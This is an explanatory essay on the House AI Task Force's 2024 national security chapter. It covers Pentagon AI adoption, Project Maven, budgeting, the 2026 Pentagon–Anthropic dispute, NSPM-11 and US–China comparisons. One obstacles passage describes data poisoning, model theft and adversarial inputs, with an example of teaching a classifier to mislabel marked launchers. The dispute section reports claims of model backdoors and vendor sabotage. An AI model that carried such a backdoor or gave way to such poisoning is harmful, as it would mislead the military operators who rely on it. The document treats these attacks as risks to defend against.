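# The House AI Task Force's 2024 Report on National Security and Defense

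## The task force and its chapter on national security

The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 24 members of the US House of Representatives who studied AI policy from February to December 2024. On December 17, they published a 273-page report on subjects ranging from farming to copyright. One of its fifteen chapters, on pages 39 to 53, covers national security, mainly the Department of Defense (DOD, or the Pentagon). The report is nonbinding advice to Congress, so any change in law, spending or military policy would need a separate act by Congress or the president.

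### Origins and membership

Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries announced the task force on February 20, 2024. Members of Congress had spent the previous year holding forums and drafting bills on AI, but their efforts to pass a law had stalled, Reuters reported in *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024). The task force's mandate, which the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) published on the day of the announcement, was to produce principles, recommendations and policy proposals in consultation with the standing committees that would later have to act on them. It would not write legislation itself, GZERO Media noted in *House launches bipartisan AI task force*.

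Johnson and Jeffries each appointed twelve members. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, chaired the task force, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had studied computer science, co-chaired it. The members came from 20 House committees. Obernolte told a policy forum that they met 25 times in 2024 (The Ripon Society, *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force*, 2025).

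National security became more prominent in the leaders' account of the project as the year went on. At the launch, Johnson said that AI could transform "our economy and our society". In the statement that the Office of Hakeem Jeffries released with *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), Johnson repeated the sentence almost exactly but replaced "our society" with "national security". Defense was still one subject among many. When Obernolte presented the report to the press, he and several colleagues named sexual imagery made or shared without consent as the most urgent problem, according to the law firm DLA Piper in *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024).

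The full report contains seven principles and 66 key findings, but it gives the number of recommendations as 85 in one place and 89 in another. In commentary on the report, DLA Piper used 89, while Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, used 85. The task force endorsed no specific bill. Its main preference was for what Obernolte called a sectoral approach, under which the agencies that already regulate medicines, cars or aircraft also handle AI in those fields, and Congress creates no new AI regulator. The national security chapter similarly leaves the Pentagon's use of AI to the committees that already oversee the Pentagon.

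### The findings and recommendations

The chapter presents key findings and four recommendations. The main findings support wide military use of AI, and the broadest is that AI is a critical component of national security. The task force treated AI as a dual-use technology, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. For example, software that recognizes objects in photographs can sort a family album or identify a vehicle in drone footage. Kudrin and colleagues summarized the point by saying that AI can both protect and harm national security.

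The task force also found that US adversaries are already adopting AI and putting it to military use. Much of this part of the chapter concerns China. A related finding is that American forces must be able to use AI anywhere in the world, in peace and in war, including in contested environments, where an enemy can jam, cut or attack communications and equipment. This is difficult because many AI services run in distant data centers, which a unit cannot reach if it has lost its connection.

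The task force also found that AI can "vastly improve" the Pentagon's business processes, meaning its administrative work. The Office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) is in charge of spreading data tools and AI within the Pentagon. The chapter includes a long history of the department's AI projects, among them Project Maven, which applied AI to drone video.

Hardly anyone in Washington would dispute the task force's claim that AI matters to national security. Evidence can support or contradict its claims about whether AI improves Pentagon business processes and how far China has militarized AI.

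The four recommendations, all addressed to Congress, are these:

- Focus congressional oversight on AI activities for national security.
- Support expanded AI training at DOD.
- Continue oversight of policies on autonomous weapons, which are weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The main such policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.
- Support international cooperation on AI used in military contexts.

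The task force listed ordinary legislative tools for oversight (briefings, hearings and letters) and wanted the House Armed Services Committee to take a leading part, as The Washington Times (2024) reported the day after publication. It added that members of Congress and their staff vary in how well they understand AI, and that those who brief them should allow for this. None of the four recommendations sets a deadline, a funding amount or a measure of success. Two of them call on Congress to "continue" or "expand" work, which implies that the work is already under way.

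### Who informed the chapter, and what it left out

Appendix II of the report lists the task force's events and their participants. The only participants listed for the national security session are the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The appendix lists outside experts for most of the other panels, but no academic, arms-control specialist, former official or critic of military AI for this one.

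The task force also held separate roundtables with the heads of AI companies, and across all subjects it spoke to more than 100 experts from industry, universities, government and civil society, according to the Office of Ted Lieu in *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026). Some of these people may well have discussed defense, and members and staff could read published work. But on the public record, the only participants in the dedicated session were the agencies whose conduct the chapter describes, and the company heads at the roundtables included potential suppliers to those agencies. This fits poorly with the chapter's own advice that oversight "would ideally include hearing from those inside and outside the government."

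The chapter could still be accurate, since the Pentagon knows more about its own AI projects than anyone else, and part of that knowledge is classified. The effect is more likely to be on emphasis, because an agency asked about its programs will tend to describe what it has started and what it plans, and may have less to say about projects that failed. Readers should therefore want outside evidence, such as audits, before accepting the chapter's account of the Pentagon's progress.

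Appendix IV lists subjects the task force did not fully explore, including two that are central to national security. One is the intelligence community, even though ODNI was one of the two participants in the session. The other is export control policy, the rules on which chips and other technologies American companies may sell abroad, which is a main instrument of US competition with China. That omission mattered by February 2025, when task force member Ami Bera, a California Democrat, was asked about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and whether American-made chips had powered its work. Bera expected the new administration to use export controls, then asked, "What does that look like?"

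Competition policy is in the same appendix. Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty objected to that placement in Iyer and Hendrix's (2024) collection, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, arguing that the concentration of power in a handful of large AI firms is itself a threat to national security and resilience. The argument has some force in defense, where a military that relies on few suppliers has few alternatives if one of them fails or refuses to supply it.

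### Earlier reports on the same ground

The chapter had a much larger predecessor. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent federal body, in 2018 to advise it and the president on AI and defense. The commission had 15 members and was chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. By November 2019 it had received more than 200 briefings, some classified, and it completed its work in 2021. NSCAI's *The Final Report* has 16 chapters, a table of funding, draft legislative language and separate "blueprints" that break the recommendations into steps.

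According to the task force's report, the commission made 543 recommendations and the government has enacted more than 100 of them, about a fifth. Tara Rigler, a former spokesperson for the commission, told The Batch for *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* that lawmakers had put 19 of the recommendations into the 2021 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law through which Congress sets defense policy. Her figure is smaller because it covers only that law.

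Much of what the task force recommended in 2024 has a counterpart in NSCAI's earlier work. The commission had written chapters on technical talent in government and on autonomous weapons, and in the latter it called for steps with both allies and competitors to reduce the risks. It also had chapters on intelligence and technology protection, the two subjects the task force left for later. In the first, it argued that rapid adoption of AI would benefit intelligence more than any other national security mission. In the second, it discussed how to keep American know-how from rivals. The commission wanted the foundations for widespread use of AI across DOD to be in place by 2025, and the task force published its report two weeks before that year began.

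The House Armed Services Committee's Future of Defense Task Force, led by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Seth Moulton, had also examined some of these issues. In 2020 it found that the Pentagon had the wrong mindset about AI and unmanned systems, as Route Fifty reported in *Pentagon needs more aggressive attitude on AI, lawmakers say* (2020). Its members later reviewed progress on their recommendations. According to the Office of Seth Moulton's *Future of Defense Taskforce Implementation Report* (2023), the government had fully or nearly carried out 14 of the 55 recommendations and had partly carried out or begun another 34, while seven had stalled or faced serious barriers. The recommendations covered defense in general, and the tally is generous because officials can claim partial credit for starting a program. Still, progress on these recommendations could be counted, which would be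 much harder for a recommendation to continue oversight.

On May 15, 2024, a bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy. Critics said it lacked specific calls to action and legislative proposals. Kudrin and colleagues judged that the House report goes further, because the senators wanted to lay a foundation while the House members meant to give the next Congress a tool for writing policy. That is largely a difference in stated purpose. The judgment may be fair for the report as a whole, which makes 85 or 89 recommendations. But the national security chapter makes four general recommendations and endorses no bill, so the criticism of the Senate roadmap applies to it too.

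### Reception

Most early responses to the report focused on other chapters. Iyer and Hendrix gathered fifteen responses in the three days after publication, and nearly all are about civil rights, children's safety, copyright or whether federal law should override state law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed the report's sector-by-sector approach in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024). The Computing Research Association also approved of the report but wanted laws to follow it, according to its *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024).

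Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, was the only respondent in the collection to object to the national security findings. Brennan thought the whole report "heavily tipped in favor of AI adoption", even in fields where the benefits of large AI systems are unproven, and named defense as a sector where adoption meets few legislative hurdles. As evidence, Brennan cited the NDAA that Congress had passed that same week, which included provisions to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI and, in Brennan's view, to entrench private companies there. The point about hurdles is a good one, since Congress was writing binding law to accelerate military AI while the task force offered general advice on overseeing it.

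The Washington Times and Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group, described the chapter differently. The newspaper reported that the task force wanted Congress to take "a more aggressive role" in overseeing AI for national security, including weapons. Alliance for the Future said the chapter documents the Pentagon's adoption of AI at length and then recommends "iterating on existing oversight powers and training programs". The advocacy group's description is closer to the text. The phrase "robust oversight" and the role proposed for the Armed Services Committee give the newspaper's account some support, but that committee already oversaw the Pentagon, and the task force proposed no new power, office or reporting duty for it.

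### After December 2024

The task force finished its work when it delivered the report. Obernolte called the report a "checklist for future congresses." He and Bera hoped that House leaders would turn the group into a select committee, a body set up for one subject, which could help advance AI bills. Obernolte told FedScoop that the existing policy committees resisted the idea. In June 2025, task force member Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said that members of both parties were encouraging Johnson to create a successor but that its prospects were uncertain, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025).

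On April 27, 2026, Lieu and Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 earlier proposals and draws on the task force's recommendations. Its six titles cover standards, research, federal agencies' use of AI, workers and small businesses, deepfakes, and education, according to Nextgov's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package* (2026). No title covers defense. The bill went to seven committees, not including Armed Services or Intelligence, according to the U.S. Congress' record of the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026).

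The absence probably reflects how Congress works more than any loss of interest. Defense policy has its own annual bill, which Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold describe in *The NDAA* (2026) as one of the few that Congress must pass every year. In *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026), Kraus found that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has taken place inside that bill. The version that became law in December 2025 contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of them meant to speed up adoption at the Pentagon, where obstacles had persisted.

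## Getting AI into the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

### Project Maven

The task force treated Project Maven as the Pentagon's first large use of AI. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set it up in April 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. An analyst might spend hours noting each vehicle or person that appeared in a feed. Maven's engineers trained image-recognition software on frames labeled by hand. The software could then mark vehicles and people automatically, leaving the analyst to judge what they meant. By the end of 2017, units fighting the Islamic State were using early versions.

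The Pentagon also learned early from Maven that a commercial developer might stop working on a military project. Google supplied some of the software, but in 2018 thousands of its employees protested and the company decided not to renew its contract. Other firms, most prominently Palantir, continued the work. In 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, took over most of the project.

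By then Maven covered much more than video. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts imagery, radar tracks and other reports on one map, suggests possible targets and helps staff match them to available weapons. In May 2025 NGA's director said that more than 20,000 people were using Maven. That same month the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to about $1.3 billion. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the system a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget, and to move oversight from NGA to the CDAO.

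US Central Command officials said in 2024 that Maven had helped them find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. In March 2026, The Washington Post reported that American forces in the war with Iran were using Maven with Anthropic's language model Claude to suggest and rank targets. These accounts are good evidence that the military has adopted Maven but weak evidence that it is accurate.

### The obstacles to adoption

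Maven had senior backing from the start and still took nine years to grow from a small team into a department-wide program. The task force listed obstacles that help explain why many other projects move more slowly.

Several of the obstacles concern data. Many Pentagon systems are old and store records in incompatible formats, so a team that wants to use AI must often connect or replace those systems first. Much of the data is also unlabeled. A program that recognizes missile launchers learns from images in which someone has marked the launchers, and for military images that person may need expertise and a security clearance. Labels matter less for training language models, which learn mostly from ordinary text, but testers still need correct answers to compare with a model's output.

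In other cases contractors own the data. If the manufacturer of an aircraft holds the rights to its maintenance records, the Pentagon may have to pay for them before it can train software to predict breakdowns, and a competing supplier may have no access. Secrecy also limits access to data inside the government. Staff cleared for one classified program often cannot see another's data, and a model trained on both could reveal the first program's secrets to users from the second.

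Pooling data would help with these problems but would increase the damage from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data. An enemy could, for instance, teach an image classifier to mistake any launcher with a certain marking for a truck. Attackers can also steal a finished model, feed it inputs designed to fool it, or tamper with software from a supplier. Defending against these attacks requires security checks and testing, which take time and may have to start again with each new model.

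Lost connections would be especially serious in a war in the Pacific, where forces would operate far apart and depend on satellite links and undersea cables. A ship or island base that lost contact would need a smaller model that could run on its own hardware with limited power and cooling.

The remaining obstacles are hiring and the incentives of the officials who buy technology. The Pentagon competes for AI specialists with companies that can pay far more and hire faster. An official who buys an unproven product that fails may face an investigation, while delays mostly harm other people. Buying from a familiar supplier is therefore safer for the official, even when a new one has better technology.

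The CDAO was a small office for a department of about three million people, and it had unfilled civilian posts. The task force reported that the office had 177 people on board and 49 military personnel, with authority for up to 197 civilian posts. The report doesn't make clear whether the 177 include the 49. If they do, the office had 128 civilians and 69 vacancies, or about a third of its authorized civilian posts. If the 177 are all civilians, only 20 posts were vacant.

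### Why the budget process suits software badly

The Pentagon decides what to fund through planning, programming, budgeting and execution (PPBE), a process that dates from the 1960s. In the planning stage, senior officials study threats and set priorities. During programming, the military services turn those priorities into five-year spending proposals, which Pentagon leaders review and adjust. Budgeting converts the first year of the plan into a detailed request, which the president sends to Congress. After Congress appropriates the money, the services spend it in the execution stage and report on the results.

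Under the normal schedule for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, planning takes place in late 2024 and early 2025, programming in the spring and summer of 2025, and the final budget review that fall. Money therefore arrives about two years after planning starts. It can take longer because Congress often misses the October deadline and passes a stopgap law that generally forbids new programs.

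This timetable is tolerable for an aircraft carrier, which takes years to build and lasts for decades. But software developers release a first version, watch how people use it and change it repeatedly. PPBE requires officials to describe a purchase long before they can know which product will be best. Congress also divides money into categories such as research, procurement and operations, but a software team may do all three kinds of work in the same week. Moving money between categories or programs can require approval from congressional committees.

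The delay is a bigger problem for AI because models improve quickly. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that AI time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If the trend held, time horizons would double about 6.7 times in 24 months, so if models could do one-hour tasks when planning began, their successors could do roughly 100-hour tasks when the money arrived.

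That figure depends heavily on the doubling time. METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, or one doubling every 4.2 months. At that slower rate, the horizon would grow about fiftyfold in two years. Longer time horizons on software tasks also do not make a model a hundred times better at reading radar. And the delay does less harm if officials budget for AI services in general and choose the model later, because they can then spend the same money on whatever is newest.

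In March 2024, a commission Congress had created to study PPBE recommended replacing the process. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has concentrated on purchasing. In March 2025 he made a faster procedure for buying software the default, and in November 2025 he began grouping weapons programs into portfolios whose managers have more freedom to shift resources. Congress wrote parts of this approach into the NDAA that became law the next month. These reforms speed up buying once money is available, but they do little to shorten the two years of budgeting that come first.

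### Instructions for buyers

The task force also cited *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The auditors asked 13 private companies how they buy AI and compared the answers with Pentagon practice. Some companies stressed the need to settle intellectual property and data rights during contract negotiations, which bears directly on the problem of contractor-owned data. The auditors found that many parts of the Pentagon were already acquiring AI, but the department had no common guidance for doing so and no timetable for writing any. A 2022 GAO review had reported that experts agreed the right infrastructure would be essential to using AI widely in weapon systems.

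In 2023, GAO recommended that the CDAO prioritize department-wide guidance and that the Army, Navy and Air Force each write their own afterward. The Pentagon agreed to all four recommendations, but GAO's public record, last updated in May 2025, marks none as completed. GAO considered the CDAO recommendation partly addressed because the office had published an AI adoption strategy and was drafting an aid for decision-makers. The services were still waiting for the CDAO, although Air Force officials expected to finish by January 2026.

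The services may have made progress since then. Hegseth issued a new AI strategy on January 9, 2026, with at least one firm rule for every buyer, that contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use." That rule covers what the military may do with a product, but it doesn't give contracting officers the kind of help GAO had in mind, such as how to test the product, what data rights to demand or how to avoid dependence on one supplier.

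### Training and office work

Congress and the administration have both acted on the task force's recommendation to expand AI training. The NDAA of December 2025 requires the Pentagon to add AI to its annual cybersecurity training. That training reaches nearly everyone in the department, but the AI portion may be only a short lesson on risks. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a more ambitious program in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to develop a curriculum on using AI systems and understanding their limits. It also called for a reserve of AI experts outside government to help when needed.

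The need for training grew quickly because the Pentagon gave staff AI tools before training them. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website where military and civilian personnel can use commercial language models for tasks such as research, drafting and summarizing documents. It started with Google's Gemini and later added other companies' models. By May 2026 the Pentagon counted more than 1.3 million users, or over 40 percent of its workforce.

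This is the largest test so far of the task force's finding that AI can "vastly improve" the Pentagon's business processes. The number of users shows that access is no longer the main barrier for routine office work. But it doesn't measure how much time people saved or how often they had to correct mistakes, and it may include people who tried the site only once. Faster contracts, fewer payment errors or a clean audit would be better evidence. The Pentagon failed its annual audit for the eighth year in a row in December 2025, but that was too soon after the launch for the new tools to have made a difference.

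The CDAO lost some of its independence in August 2025, when the Pentagon placed it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. It had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. The change could bring AI research closer to its users, but having another official between the CDAO and the department's leaders could make it harder for the office to persuade powerful military services to share data. The transfer of Maven to the CDAO in 2026 suggests that the office gained responsibilities despite its lower rank.

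### The dispute with Anthropic

The task force warned that the Pentagon does not control the commercial companies that develop advanced AI. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, which makes Claude, illustrated this risk. The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

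Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed history. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the CDAO awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

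In fall 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk or might force it to provide Claude without the limits. To do that, the Pentagon would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense.

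Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company, and formally designated it a supply chain risk on March 3.

The government's main argument was about who makes military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over lawful operations for which elected leaders and commanders are responsible. In the four-page memo that justified the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press and its questioning of how the military had used Claude during an operation. Michael later said in a court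 declaration that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but that the Pentagon would have had to call the company for permission in real time.

Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. The company argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address," so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

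The evidence before Lin did not support the claim of sabotage. Neither side disputed that Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. The company enforces its limits only through contracts. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before use. The government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings people cannot readily inspect. The government's own conduct also weakened the claim. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

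The government had a better argument about future models. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington said it hardly mattered whether the court looked at the current model, because AI "three months from now will be totally different," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A model that Anthropic cannot change may be safe from interference today, but it soon becomes outdated, and the Pentagon must then go back to the company for a replacement, which gives the company continuing influence. The same is true of every other supplier of advanced models, so this is a stronger argument for using several suppliers than for singling out Anthropic.

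Two courts reached opposite results because Hegseth had used two different laws. On August 27 Lin struck down the designation made under one of them, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views and denied it a fair process. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin noted that the Pentagon remains free to choose its suppliers.

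On September 25 the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*) and rejected the claim of retaliation. Katsas wrote that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice.

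The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Anthropic from the purchases that the 2018 law covers, but the broader bans are no longer in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as reported in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

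The dispute partly supports the task force's warning. Neither a $200 million agreement nor a threat to invoke the Defense Production Act persuaded Anthropic to drop its two limits, and the Pentagon had used Claude so widely that it gave itself six months to remove it. But the Pentagon could turn to competitors. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, and in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with several companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks. The Pentagon has much more power over any single developer than over the whole industry, and that power would shrink if several leading companies insisted on the same limits.

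### NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026, while the lawsuits were under way. It replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence community and other agencies that do national security work. Its stated policy is to speed up AI adoption, adapt commercial products, make sure they are reliable and controllable, and keep commanders and agency heads accountable for their use. Trump also ordered a classified annex and a revision of Directive 3000.09.

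Several of its orders address obstacles that the task force listed. Agencies had 120 days, until early October, to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly obtain the most advanced models from multiple vendors. They were to begin exchanging data and models across separate classified networks, agree on standard testing methods and set basic security practices. Another order called for a plan for secure computing facilities and a test range for AI. New data centers would give agencies more capacity but do little for a unit in the Pacific that had lost its connection. Some of the orders also depend on funding from Congress.

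The contract terms respond to the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which personnel depend, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. According to Lin, Anthropic already lacked the technical ability to do any of this to a running model. But a company that forbids certain uses by contract might still count as able to "prevent use." If agencies read the clause that way, it would reinforce Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule and extend the principle to the intelligence agencies.

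Trump also directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring advised AI suppliers to expect the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements. The threat of termination gives the government leverage, but the exceptions let it keep working with a company it needs even if it rejects that company's conduct.

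The memorandum prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and requires agencies to respect civil liberties. The privacy advocacy group EPIC dismissed such language as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The prohibition also does not address Anthropic's objection, which was about surveillance that AI makes newly practical and that current law may allow. Only Congress could change the law to close that gap.

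## China and other adversaries

The task force found that US adversaries are adopting and militarizing AI, and supported this with a series of claims about China. A few directly concern China's military. The others are about its economy and research, and their sources vary considerably in quality.

### The claims about China

The best documented claim is that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, because the Chinese government announced the goal itself. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan is good evidence of China's goals, but it doesn't show that China will achieve them.

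The task force also reported that AI could create $600 billion a year in economic value for China. The number comes from a 2022 article by the consulting firm McKinsey, *The next frontier for AI in China could add $600 billion*, which estimated AI's potential value in transportation, manufacturing, business software and health care. Self-driving vehicles accounted for $335 billion, more than half of the total, partly because they would crash less often. According to *China's AI ROI*, the researchers interviewed more than 50 experts and analyzed market data from October and November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. The $600 billion is a forecast of civilian gains by about 2030, and McKinsey warned that companies would need to invest heavily to realize them.

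The task force's claim that China has a top-three place in global AI rankings has a mismatched footnote. The wording resembles McKinsey's statement that Stanford University ranks China among the top three countries for "global AI vibrancy", but the footnote cites the Global AI Index, a separate ranking by the British news outlet Tortoise Media. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines vibrancy as the level of AI activity, development and impact in a country. The tool combines 42 indicators for 36 countries, with default weights from a panel of experts. Tortoise uses 122 indicators for 83 countries, including some that are not specific to AI, such as total public spending on research.

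The mismatch barely weakens the claim, since both rankings put China second. But "top three" doesn't show how far China is behind first place. Tortoise gave the United States 100 points, China 54 and Singapore 32, according to Coughlin's *The world's AI superpowers ranked*. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI called China "a distant second" in its *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), published a month before the task force's report. Stanford's ranking also provides little information about armed forces, because its indicators cover things like degree programs, AI laws and public opinion.

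China does lead in patent applications, journal publications and citations. McKinsey, using Stanford's data, credited China with about a third of the world's AI journal papers and citations in 2021. China granted more than 44,000 AI patents from 2017 to 2023 and the United States more than 15,000, according to MeriTalk's *US Ahead of China in AI Innovation, Stanford Ranking Says*.

The task force's point about large labeled data sets is plausible for civilian AI, since China has more than a billion internet users, extensive camera networks and many workers who label data for low pay. But software cannot learn to recognize an American destroyer from pictures of shoppers, and China's military has little combat data of its own because the country has not fought a major war since 1979. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found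 Chinese defense experts worried about shortages of usable military data, a problem also familiar to American defense experts.

Chinese leaders have openly said they plan to militarize AI. The 2017 plan called for using AI in national defense, and in 2022 President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to speed up developing unmanned and "intelligent" combat capabilities. Like the 2030 goal, these statements are evidence of China's intent but not of its progress.

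The task force's weakest claim is that the Chinese Communist Party has lower ethical standards for using AI as a weapon. It wrote that these standards raise "grave concerns", as Kudrin and colleagues noted, but it appears to have cited no source for them. Strong evidence shows that China uses AI in ways American law would restrict at home. Chinese police, for example, have used facial recognition to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. That makes the claim believable, but a government can repress its citizens and still want tight control over its weapons. The experts in Bresnick's review worried that military AI would be unreliable or hard for commanders to trust. Chinese researchers also published more papers on responsible AI than Americans did in 2025, after trailing by 322 to 788 the year before, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*.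 But publication counts are weak evidence of how an army will behave. A fair test would compare the two militaries' rules for testing and using weapons, but China publishes far less about its rules than the Pentagon does.

### Papers, patents and money

Counts of patents and papers mainly measure activity. A patent application describes an invention that may never work or find a buyer, and Chinese local governments have for years encouraged filing with subsidies. Paper counts give a study on detecting tumors the same weight as one on detecting tanks, and they omit secret military research. Citations are a somewhat better guide to quality. CIW found that China leads in citations of papers, but that later inventors cite American patents more often than Chinese ones.

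Even excellent research strengthens a military only when troops can use it. Ding (2023) argues in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* that observers overrate China because they look at its ability to invent and neglect its weaker record of spreading new technology through the economy. The same reasoning applies to an army, which needs working communications and trained operators as well as good software.

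The task force's chapter on research used measures that were missing from its national security chapter, and on these the United States was ahead. American companies attracted $47.4 billion of private AI investment in 2022 and Chinese companies $13.4 billion. Stanford had already published the 2023 figures, which showed a much larger American lead. Newer numbers appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and in Quartz's account of its findings.

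| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2022 | $47.4 billion | $13.4 billion | Task force |
| Private AI investment, 2023 | $67.2 billion | $7.8 billion | Stanford HAI |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Quartz |
| Notable AI models, 2023 | 61 | 15 | Stanford HAI |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | Stanford HAI |

The American lead in private investment grew from about 3.5 to 1 in 2022 to 23 to 1 in 2025. These numbers understate China's spending because they leave out government guidance funds, through which the Chinese state invests in companies. China doubled its output of notable models between 2023 and 2025 while its recorded private investment rose by little more than half, so investment is a poor guide to how good the models are.

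### The gap between Chinese and American models

American models had a clear lead when the task force published its report, but that lead soon shrank. In February 2025, Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model, and the two countries have traded first place several times since, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). By March 2026, Anthropic's best model led by 2.7%.

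That percentage makes the gap sound more precise than it is. It comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, scored 1,464. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so only the difference between them matters. A lead of *d* points implies an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so with a 39-point lead, voters would be expected to prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. Voters' preferences are also weak evidence of whether a model can plan a supply route or break into a network.

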